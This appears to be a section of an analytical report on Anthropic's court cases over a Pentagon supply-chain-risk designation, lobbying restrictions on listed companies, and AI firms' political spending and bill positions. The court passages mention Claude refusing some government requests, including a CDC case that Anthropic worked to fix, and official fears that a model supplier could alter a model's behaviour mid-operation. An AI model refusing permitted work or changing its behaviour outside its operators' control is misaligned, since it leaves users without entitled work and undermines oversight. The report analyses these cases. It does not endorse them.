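Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to go to two courts, the D.C. Circuit for the FASCSA designation and a district court in California for the other three orders. It also used the Pentagon's reconsideration procedure, without success. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3 and that Anthropic then filed a second petition to extend its challenge to the new decision.

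### What Anthropic said it stood to lose

Anthropic claimed both financial and reputational harm, as companies have reason to do under the legal tests. It told Lin that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and that investors had raised similar concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

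Anthropic forecast that if all the orders took full effect, it would lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. It also called the designation and the officials' posts a "direct attack on the company's reputation".

Of these claims, only the partner's switch involved a specific sale that Anthropic had already lost, since customers who ask worried questions may still stay. The range from 50% to 100% mostly shows that Anthropic expected to lose at least half of this business and did not know how much more. However, the government didn't submit evidence against the estimate, and trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members had already seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

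Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, so that agreement could account for only a small part of the forecast loss of several billion dollars. Most of the loss would have come from other customers, because Hegseth's post would have forced every company with military work to choose between Claude and the Pentagon.

Amodei was more reassuring to customers, writing on March 5 that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of them unaffected because it covered only their use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. This doesn't necessarily contradict the forecast, which assumed that Trump's and Hegseth's much broader bans would also stand. Still, a company in this position has an incentive to play down the harm to its customers while emphasizing it in court.

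The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), issued on April 8, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation and described Anthropic's interests as "primarily financial in nature". The judges reasoned that a hearing before the designation would have been valuable to Anthropic only as a way to keep profitable contracts. They also found no sign that the company had become more cautious in its public statements, so they considered the remaining effects of any retaliation financial too.

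The judges accepted that some of the harm was irreparable. But they gave more weight to the Pentagon's choice of AI supplier during a war than to "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They suggested that the refusal might even have been good for business. Amodei had told employees that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes" and that its app had reached second place in the App Store. The judges also quoted an article in the trade publication Digiday suggesting that the lost $200 million might be Silicon Valley's best marketing spending in years.

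Lin viewed reputation differently, reasoning that an official finding that a company is a potential adversary puts its reputation at stake whatever happens to its sales. The two courts were applying different tests, since Lin was deciding whether the Constitution entitled Anthropic to a hearing, while the judges in Washington were deciding whether it could wait a few months for a ruling.

### What happened to Anthropic's business afterwards

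The broadest bans were in force for only 27 days, from February 27 to March 26. During those weeks, consumers downloaded the app in large numbers, while business customers asked anxious questions and some contractors looked for ways to stop using Claude. A person who admires the company loses nothing by installing an app, but a contractor that keeps Claude may be risking its largest customer.

The government pointed to press reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, and by September the company's reported valuation had passed $900 billion. Lin gave the revenue reports little weight because she had suspended the orders by then, so the reports did not show how Anthropic would do with the orders in force.

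Her reasoning doesn't apply to the FASCSA designation, which no court suspended. Anthropic was growing while that ban was in force, which suggests it can absorb the loss of Pentagon work. This is uncertain, though, because it isn't clear how strictly the government enforced the ban. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April that the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an opinion piece, says that government employees and contractors were reportedly still using Claude after Lin's injunction.

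Rapid growth can also hide a large loss of business. If, for example, Anthropic's revenue for a year were $47 billion but would have been $50 billion without the dispute, the dispute would have cost it $3 billion, even if its revenue were several times the previous year's. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the company says the blacklisting has cost it billions in lost business, but Anthropic has an interest in the figure and outsiders can't check it.

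A better test, which Anthropic has the records to run, would compare two groups of its business customers that were similar before February 2026, except that only one group did government work. If the government contractors cut their spending on Claude while the others increased theirs, the difference would be a fair estimate of the damage.

The September ruling may also cause losses that were not visible earlier. The National Law Review expects the Pentagon to enforce the ban more actively now that a court has upheld it.

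### Why the judge in California ruled for Anthropic

Lin decided most of the case in Anthropic's favour on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for what it said in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Much of her evidence came from the government's own explanations. Michael had written that Anthropic became a greater risk partly because it was engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". He also announced the designation the day after Amodei's public refusal, before anyone at the Pentagon had written a risk assessment.

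The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because government lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of its contract. If that was the real fear, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have prevented the designation, so Anthropic's refusal to sign could not fully explain it.

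She also found that the government should have let Anthropic respond before the designation. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that it can't access a model after delivery. The delivered model does not change by itself, the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. A short meeting could have resolved the concern. Michael repeated his warning in a sworn statement on March 17 but left it out of the next one a week later.

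Lin relied on the Hesai decision, which the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. That decision, a partial victory for the Chinese sensor maker, helped Anthropic establish that it was entitled to a hearing.

Lin also held that the Pentagon had misapplied Section 3252. She read its wording about an adversary as referring to covert acts, such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) notes that in March she had rejected the "Orwellian notion" that disagreement could make an American company a potential adversary. The Pentagon had also skipped steps. It never explained which milder measures it had considered, and although its rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, Michael wrote the assessment while he was still negotiating the contract.

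The ruling does not force the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. Lin also rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The government had some evidence for this concern. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. An officer planning an operation could reasonably find that unacceptable. But the Pentagon could have avoided the problem by using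 another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help it do.

### Why the appeals court in Washington ruled against it

The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1 on September 25. The main question was what it means to "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. The majority wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

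The majority did not need to find that Anthropic had acted in bad faith, and it accepted that Lin had reasonably concluded that the company had not. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests. In one such case, which Lin had discussed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

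Katsas had suggested this approach at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him setting aside the fear of a "kill switch" and turning to the concern that "the model is unpredictable". Every large AI model is unpredictable, as Axios points out, so the same reasoning could apply to Anthropic's competitors. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

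Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have stopped doing business with it without labeling it a threat. The majority replied that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much. It also accepted that the Pentagon wanted to cut ties completely and did not have to review each use of Claude separately. The majority found that the need for speed justified acting without a hearing first.

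Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the statute. Otherwise, the government could designate any supplier that enforces lawful conditions the government dislikes. At the hearing, she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

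According to the National Law Review, the majority's reading could let an agency call a software company a supply chain risk because the company can cut off customers who don't pay, and so can deny the government access. If that is right, the designation is very poor evidence that a company's product is dangerous, because it would also fit much ordinary software.

The courts were reading differently worded statutes, but they also disagreed directly about retaliation. The Washington majority held that the contract dispute caused the designation, and noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's safety advocacy and kept trying to do business with it. Lin saw the continued negotiations as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage.

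Both views have some support. Hegseth made his threat on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract terms, so refusing those terms would probably have brought some penalty even without publicity. But a dispute over terms doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, or why Michael listed its press statements as a source of risk. The refusal probably caused the break, but the punishment would probably have been much narrower without the publicity.

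Anthropic won one of the two cases and lost the other, but the win removed the restrictions that account for most of the forecast loss. Lin's ruling ended the government-wide ban and the ban on dealing with military contractors. The order that survives covers work for the Pentagon.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in its support. The America First Policy Institute opposed the request in November. The government responded on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Lin's earlier injunction is also under appeal in the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

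### How competitors reacted

Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. In a memo to his staff, which The Information published, Amodei called the agreement's safety measures "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. He was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, so the memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to. The D.C. Circuit later cited the memo as a sign of how badly Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon had deteriorated.

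Other companies had a clear commercial reason not to follow Anthropic. Hegseth's January order required any company that wanted a Pentagon AI contract to allow all lawful uses, and a competitor that insisted on Anthropic's limits could expect the same treatment.

Some employees of rival AI developers took Anthropic's side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief from OpenAI and Google staff, who filed in their personal capacities. In California, 38 people who work at major AI companies told Lin that the orders would discourage experts from discussing the technology's risks. Four trade associations, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also supported Anthropic in Washington, but no major rival developer filed a brief there in its own name before the September ruling.

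This split fits the companies' incentives. As with lobbying, each rival could let others object and still benefit from limits on the government's power to blacklist suppliers. Speaking up could annoy a valuable customer, and a rival could also win the contracts Anthropic lost. A trade association can object for the whole industry without exposing any one member. An employee who files in a personal capacity risks some trouble with their employer, but does not put the employer's government contracts at risk in the same way.

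The former officials are more worried about how competitors will behave in future. They wrote that "no company can make good on this commitment" to safety if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This is a prediction by people who support Anthropic's case, and there is no public count of safeguards that companies have dropped or never proposed. But the incentive they describe is real, because a developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests now knows that a court has called this manipulation.

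### Whether the refusal was a costly signal

The Pentagon saw Anthropic's refusal as publicity. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for its "own public relations". If he was right, customers can learn little from the refusal about how much Anthropic values its limits, because a company that didn't care about them might also have refused for the publicity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects refusal to cost it a $200 million contract and sees a 25% chance of a ban that would cost it another $4 billion. Its expected loss is $1.2 billion. If it expects the publicity to bring in only $300 million of new business, it will refuse only if keeping the limits is worth more than $900 million to it, so a company that cared only about money would sign. If the expected new business is $1.5 billion, even that company would refuse, and customers could not tell from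 a refusal whether a company valued the limits.

The question is therefore what Anthropic expected when it refused on February 26. The App Store ranking came later, so it isn't evidence of that. Two days before the refusal, Hegseth had said exactly what he would do, and he had the power to do much of it. Consumers' reaction was much harder to predict. Anthropic had also defended the same two limits in private e-mails since December, before the dispute was in the news. A company mainly interested in publicity would have had little reason to do that, or to keep offering the Pentagon a way to end the dispute quietly.

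Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the talks, and the two it kept are easy to defend to the public because few voters want the military to spy on them or to let an AI choose whom to kill. The company may also have expected a court to block the harshest penalties, which would make refusing less risky than it looked. Since Michael and Amodei were still exchanging drafts on March 4, nobody knows whether Anthropic would have softened the limits if the talks had continued.

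On balance, the refusal was a costly and fairly convincing signal. Anthropic risked far more than the $200 million contract when it could not know that customers would reward it. Its later gains don't change what it was prepared to lose, but they make the signal less useful in future, because other companies have now seen that defying the Pentagon can attract customers. A company that copied Anthropic today would know more about the reward, although the September ruling has also made the penalty more certain.

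Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it meant what it said about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but much weaker evidence that its models are safe or that it will keep other promises. The company withdrew its pledge to pause in the same month. The refusal also barely changed its score in the AI Safety Index.

Anthropic's openness about safety also helped its opponents. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the America First Policy Institute's brief used the company's own warnings about advanced AI against it. Anthropic had also told Lin that models such as Claude can act in ways their makers did not intend, and Katsas raised this unpredictability as a concern in Washington. Admitting a product's dangers may earn a company the trust of safety researchers, but it also gives officials statements to cite when they want to exclude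 the company.

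## Lobbying, political spending and pressure on critics

A company can ask a court to decide whether officials applied a law correctly, but to change the law itself, it has to persuade lawmakers or help elect different ones. Some of this activity is public because American law requires lobbyists and political committees to file regular reports.

### What the filings record

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that employ their own lobbyists, and firms that lobby for clients, to report every quarter. Each report names the client, the lobbyists, the bills and policies they worked on, and the federal bodies they contacted, such as the Senate. It gives a single total for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

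Federal lobbying reports don't have to show which side of a bill the filer took, which officials it met or how much it spent on each subject. If a company reports spending $500,000 and lists a tax bill, an export-control bill and the 1260H list, outsiders can't tell whether it spent $10,000 or $400,000 on the list. The reports also leave out lobbying of state governments, which have written much of America's AI safety law. A company's total normally includes what it paid to outside firms, which report the same money as income, so adding the two counts it twice.

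Election spending goes into separate reports to the Federal Election Commission. Corporations can't give money to federal candidates, but unless they are federal contractors, they can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, committees that campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them. Super PACs must name their donors, but some non-profits can spend money on politics without doing so, and donors who want privacy can give through those. Foreign companies such as DJI and Alibaba can't spend money on American elections.

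### Spending before and after a company is named

Comparing a company's lobbying reports from before and after its designation can be misleading, because its spending may already have been rising. Anthropic reported about $280,000 of federal lobbying in 2023, $720,000 in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025, a roughly tenfold increase before the Pentagon designated it in March 2026. If its spending doubled in 2026, that would be a smaller percentage increase than in either of the two previous years, and poor evidence that the designation had caused the increase.

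Anthropic was growing quickly in those years, and lawmakers were proposing more AI bills. OpenAI's reported lobbying spending rose even faster, from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. The first AI Safety Index came out only in December 2024.

Other laws make it hard to tell how much the listing affected DJI's lobbying. After the Pentagon listed the company in October 2022, Congress barred federal agencies from buying Chinese drones and then passed a law that threatened DJI's sales of new models to anyone in the United States. DJI would have had good reason to lobby against both laws even without the listing. A fairer test would compare it with Autel Robotics, another Chinese drone maker, which faced the same laws but was not added to the 1260H list until January 2025. If DJI's lobbying spending rose between 2022 and 2024 and Autel's didn't, the listing would be a more likely explanation,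 although DJI also had far more sales to protect.

The comparison could be misleading for Alibaba. The company lost all of its lobbyists soon after its listing, so its reported spending may fall just when it has the most reason to lobby.

### The rule that drove Alibaba's lobbyists away

The lobbyists left because of Section 851 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which took effect on June 30, 2026. It bars the Pentagon from signing a contract with a company that also has a contract with a lobbyist for anyone on the 1260H list. Akin's *Prohibition on Defense Contract Awards for Businesses That Retain Lobbyists* explains that the ban covers both oral and written contracts. It also applies when a contractor's parent company or subsidiary hired the lobbyist, because Congress corrected an apparent drafting error a year after passing the act.

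A contractor could lose Pentagon work if it hires a firm that also lobbies for a company on a restricted list, whatever it hired the firm to do, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). For example, a shipbuilder could lose its next Pentagon contract because other people at the law firm handling its tax dispute lobby for Tencent. Any amount of federal lobbying for the restricted company counts, even if it is too little to require registration.

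Contractors have a defence if they make "reasonable inquiries" and conclude that a firm isn't lobbying for a listed company. But the Pentagon issued its implementing rule only on June 29, a day before the ban began, and revised it in July. Covington's *Regulations Issued for New Restrictions on Defense Contractors Retaining Outside Consultants* (2026) notes that the rule gives no guidance on this defence.

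The June version also went further than the statute. Mondaq's *DFARS Class Deviation Implements Prohibition On Contracting With Lobbyists* reports that it covered lobbyists for Chinese companies on the Entity List or the Treasury's investment-ban list, and for any entity affiliated with the Chinese government. Lobbying firms therefore have to investigate who owns or controls a Chinese client as well as check whether it is listed, and many would find it simpler to turn the client away.

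When the lobbying ban took effect, five lobbying firms dropped Alibaba and four dropped Tencent, according to The Next Web's *Judge grants Alibaba a reprieve from the lobbying ban*. The Pentagon had given Tencent its military label in January 2025, and those four firms were still representing it almost a year and a half later. They apparently left because the ban made the label a threat to their other business, not because of the label itself.

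In a separate dispute that month, Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen AI lab of using nearly 25,000 fake accounts to harvest Claude's capabilities (The Next Web, 2026). The accusation may have embarrassed Alibaba's lobbyists, but it can't explain why Tencent's lobbyists left too.

### Alibaba's free-speech challenge

Alibaba argues that the lobbying rule violates its First Amendment rights to free speech and to petition the government, because the rule leaves it unable to hire anyone to speak for it in Washington. According to *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to DoD blacklist* (O'Keeffe, 2026), the company reasons that no established lobbying firm would give up tens of thousands of Pentagon contractors to keep one client. Alibaba also complained that it needed lobbyists to challenge the military label itself.

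The Pentagon maintains that the restriction "fully complies with the US Constitution". Its web page on the rule, *Section 851 Implementation*, describes the purpose as strengthening the integrity of the defence industry. Two members of Congress, John Moolenaar and Elise Stefanik, urged strict enforcement, arguing that contractors should not share lobbyists with companies that serve the Chinese Communist Party's military ambitions.

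The rule responds to a reasonable concern that a lobbyist working for a listed company could also learn a weapons maker's plans. It still lets Alibaba's own employees write to Congress. But Congress could have addressed the concern more narrowly, for example by barring the same individual from serving both clients. The constitutional question is roughly whether Congress is only choosing whom the Pentagon does business with, or is using the Pentagon's enormous purchasing power to deprive a company of representation.

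Alibaba asked for emergency relief on June 30, the day the rule took effect. On July 5 Judge Eumi Lee ordered the Pentagon not to apply the rule to Alibaba until she decided the request or 60 days passed after a hearing on it, whichever came first. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense* records that both sides had agreed to this arrangement, so the order was not a finding that Alibaba was right.

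Lee held the hearing on August 27 and granted Alibaba a preliminary injunction on October 26. According to Fakti.bg, which cites Reuters, she found that Alibaba was likely to succeed on this claim and that it had been harmed by losing chances to put its views to Congress and the executive branch.

The injunction protects only Alibaba and its American subsidiary. The Legal 500's *Alibaba Wins Injunction Against DOW’s CMC Lobbying Ban* (2026) confirmed in late November that the Pentagon could still enforce the rule on lobbyists for other listed companies. Two subsidiaries of the carmaker BYD filed their own suit over the rule in September. Even Alibaba may have trouble rebuilding its lobbying team, because a firm that takes it back as a client risks losing its defence clients if a higher court overturns Lee's injunction.

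For most listed companies, being on the list now rules out lobbying, one of the usual responses. They can still sue, since the rule covers lobbying and not representation in court, and the rule itself has given Alibaba and BYD another reason to sue. They can also rely on their own government. The Next Web reports that China imposed trade curbs on 56 American companies in retaliation for the June list.

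The rule also makes it harder to tell whether a company that isn't lobbying in Washington doesn't want a lobbyist or can't find one. Officials may also hear about fewer of their own mistakes, such as the Pentagon's misreading of its sources on WuXi AppTec, because companies often use lobbyists to report errors to someone who can correct them.

### AI companies' safety statements and their positions on bills

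A bad safety grade carries no such penalty, and an AI company with an F can hire any lobbyist. But the AI Safety Index includes an indicator on how companies engage with safety laws. The table gives the positions the Future of Life Institute recorded in July 2026 for the five large American developers. SB 1047 was a broader California bill than SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 315 is a frontier AI safety bill in Illinois.

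| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 315 (2026) | Federal law overriding state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | Endorsed | Supported |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed | Called for federal leadership on several issues |
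| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Trade group opposed | Supported |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

OpenAI's position has changed the most. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged senators to adopt federal licensing and outside audits. Two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Unlike opposition to a state bill, this is inconsistent with his earlier call for federal licensing.

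Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has compared the risks of AI to those of climate change, and its co-founder Shane Legg has said that AI can and should be regulated. Yet the company opposed SB 1047, and trade groups that represent Google opposed SB 53, SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. Meta opposed the RAISE Act through three affiliated groups. A trade group can take positions that some of its members don't share, so its opposition is weaker evidence of a company's views than the company's own letter.

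The Future of Life Institute concluded that statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. The mismatch at xAI comes mostly from what the company has not said. Musk told a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", but xAI has taken no public position on either of the two later state bills.

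Anthropic's statements and positions match best, although supporting these bills may cost it relatively little. If a law requires safety reports that Anthropic already publishes, its competitors bear most of the new expense. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argues that some large companies exaggerate fears about AI to obtain rules that shut out smaller rivals. His suspicion is hard to test with laws that require only what a company already does. Anthropic's support would be much more convincing if it endorsed a law that would force it to restore its pledge to pause, because it has already shown that it finds that pledge burdensome.

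The Chinese developers have influenced policy at home by helping to draft national standards. DeepSeek worked on a voluntary standard on the safety of generative AI, and Alibaba on a binding one on labelling AI-generated content. Neither is comparable to the American bills, and the voluntary standard doesn't mention the risks of the most advanced models.

### The argument about differing state laws

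Companies that oppose state bills most often cite the burden of complying with many different state laws. OpenAI wrote to California Governor Gavin Newsom in 2025 that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without making anyone safer. It asked California to align its requirements with federal and international frameworks.

Differing state requirements can be a real burden. Suppose a safety report costs $200,000 to prepare. If ten states accept the same report, the company pays little more than that. If each state requires different tests and definitions, the company could pay up to $2 million and learn very little from the extra work. The added expense could matter a good deal to a start-up, though hardly to Google.

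In 2025, the lack of a comparable federal safety law weakened the argument that California should align with federal rules. Removing the state rules could have left developers with few binding duties. Anthropic also preferred a federal law, but it endorsed SB 53 because it said the technology was moving too quickly to wait for one.

Differences between state laws also can't explain the companies' lobbying in Europe, because the EU's AI Act sets common rules for all member states. In 2023 OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the act, arguing that general models such as GPT-4 should not face strict duties unless someone adapted them for particular uses. Google DeepMind made a similar argument, and Meta sought exemptions for open-source models. All three evidently objected to some of the duties themselves.

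OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill in 2026 gives some support to its stated reason, since it praised a "common baseline" among states. But California and New York had already passed frontier AI laws by then, so another state with similar requirements would have added little to OpenAI's costs. OpenAI may sincerely dislike inconsistent laws and still have accepted this one only once it could no longer avoid similar requirements.

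### Money for elections

The largest political sum in the index's evidence is the more than $125 million that Leading the Future has raised since mid-2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman set up the group with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By May 2026 it had spent almost $16 million, through two subsidiaries, on candidates from both parties who support a national framework for AI. The group opposes what it calls "burdensome regulation", including safety tests before release and rules on liability.

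OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, says the company does not directly fund any super PAC. The distinction between the company's spending and Brockman's matters legally, but Brockman is a senior figure at OpenAI and shares in its success, so the company can benefit from his spending without being listed as a donor.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that favours AI guardrails and plans to support 30 to 50 candidates from both parties in state and federal races. That is far less than $125 million, though the amounts aren't directly comparable because the larger one is everything one group has raised and the smaller one is a single donation to another. Unspent money can also influence votes on AI bills, since lawmakers may worry that it will go to an opponent.

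Anthropic announced its $20 million gift on February 12, 2026, about two weeks before Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The gift therefore can't have been a response to the designation, although the company was already in dispute with the Pentagon. It is a fairly weak costly signal, since it was about 0.002% of the company's reported valuation later that year. Anthropic would lose more if the candidates won and passed laws that restricted it as well as its competitors.

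### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI's use of the courts has also put pressure on its critics. Musk, one of its founders, had sued to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business. In 2025, as part of that case, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, to several non-profits that were outside the case and had criticised it.

One recipient of OpenAI's subpoenas was Encode, a youth-led group that had co-sponsored SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. He said OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, and he accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog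 called The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists and congressional offices he had spoken to about the restructuring.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that such subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating with him. Kwon also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards.

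The questions about funding were reasonable, because secret payments from Musk to apparently independent critics would have been relevant to the case. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. Even if nobody at OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, a group with a handful of employees has to spend scarce time and money answering such requests, and other small groups may become more cautious after seeing it happen.

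A subpoena to a critic, unlike a defamation suit, exposes only the critic's files, so a company with something to hide can use one almost as easily as any other company. The company may still lose some goodwill among its staff. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised its subpoenas and warned that OpenAI should not become a frightening power.

Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, is also one of the seven reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index. But neither side blamed the index's grades for the dispute, since OpenAI's stated reasons for the subpoena concerned Musk and Encode's complaint concerned SB 53. The connection may be a bigger problem for the index, because OpenAI could fairly ask whether someone whose organisation it had subpoenaed should help to grade it. Revanur's grades are confidential, but the panel as a whole still placed OpenAI second.

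### Rankings or regulation?

Very little of this political activity can be tied to a safety ranking. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta lobbied on the EU's AI Act and opposed SB 1047 before the first AI Safety Index appeared in December 2024. Leading the Future says its targets are laws on testing and liability. The index records no position from xAI on either recent state bill and no campaign spending by Mistral or DeepSeek, though the companies with the worst grades would presumably be the most active if grades drove political spending.

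The index also gives companies little reason to change how they lobby. Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weighted all ten equally and OpenAI improved by two full letter grades on policy engagement, its domain score would rise by 0.2 and its overall score by about 0.03. That would be just enough to move OpenAI from a C back to a C+, but defeating a single expensive law could be worth far more to it.

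Rankings could still affect lobbying indirectly. Lawmakers may copy a ranker's criteria into a bill, and a company that ignored a low grade for lacking a safety framework will take more interest once a law requires one. If Congress proposed to make government contracts depend on a published safety grade, companies would have a direct financial reason to lobby over who does the grading and how. Alibaba and DJI already have a similar reason to lobby over the Pentagon's list.
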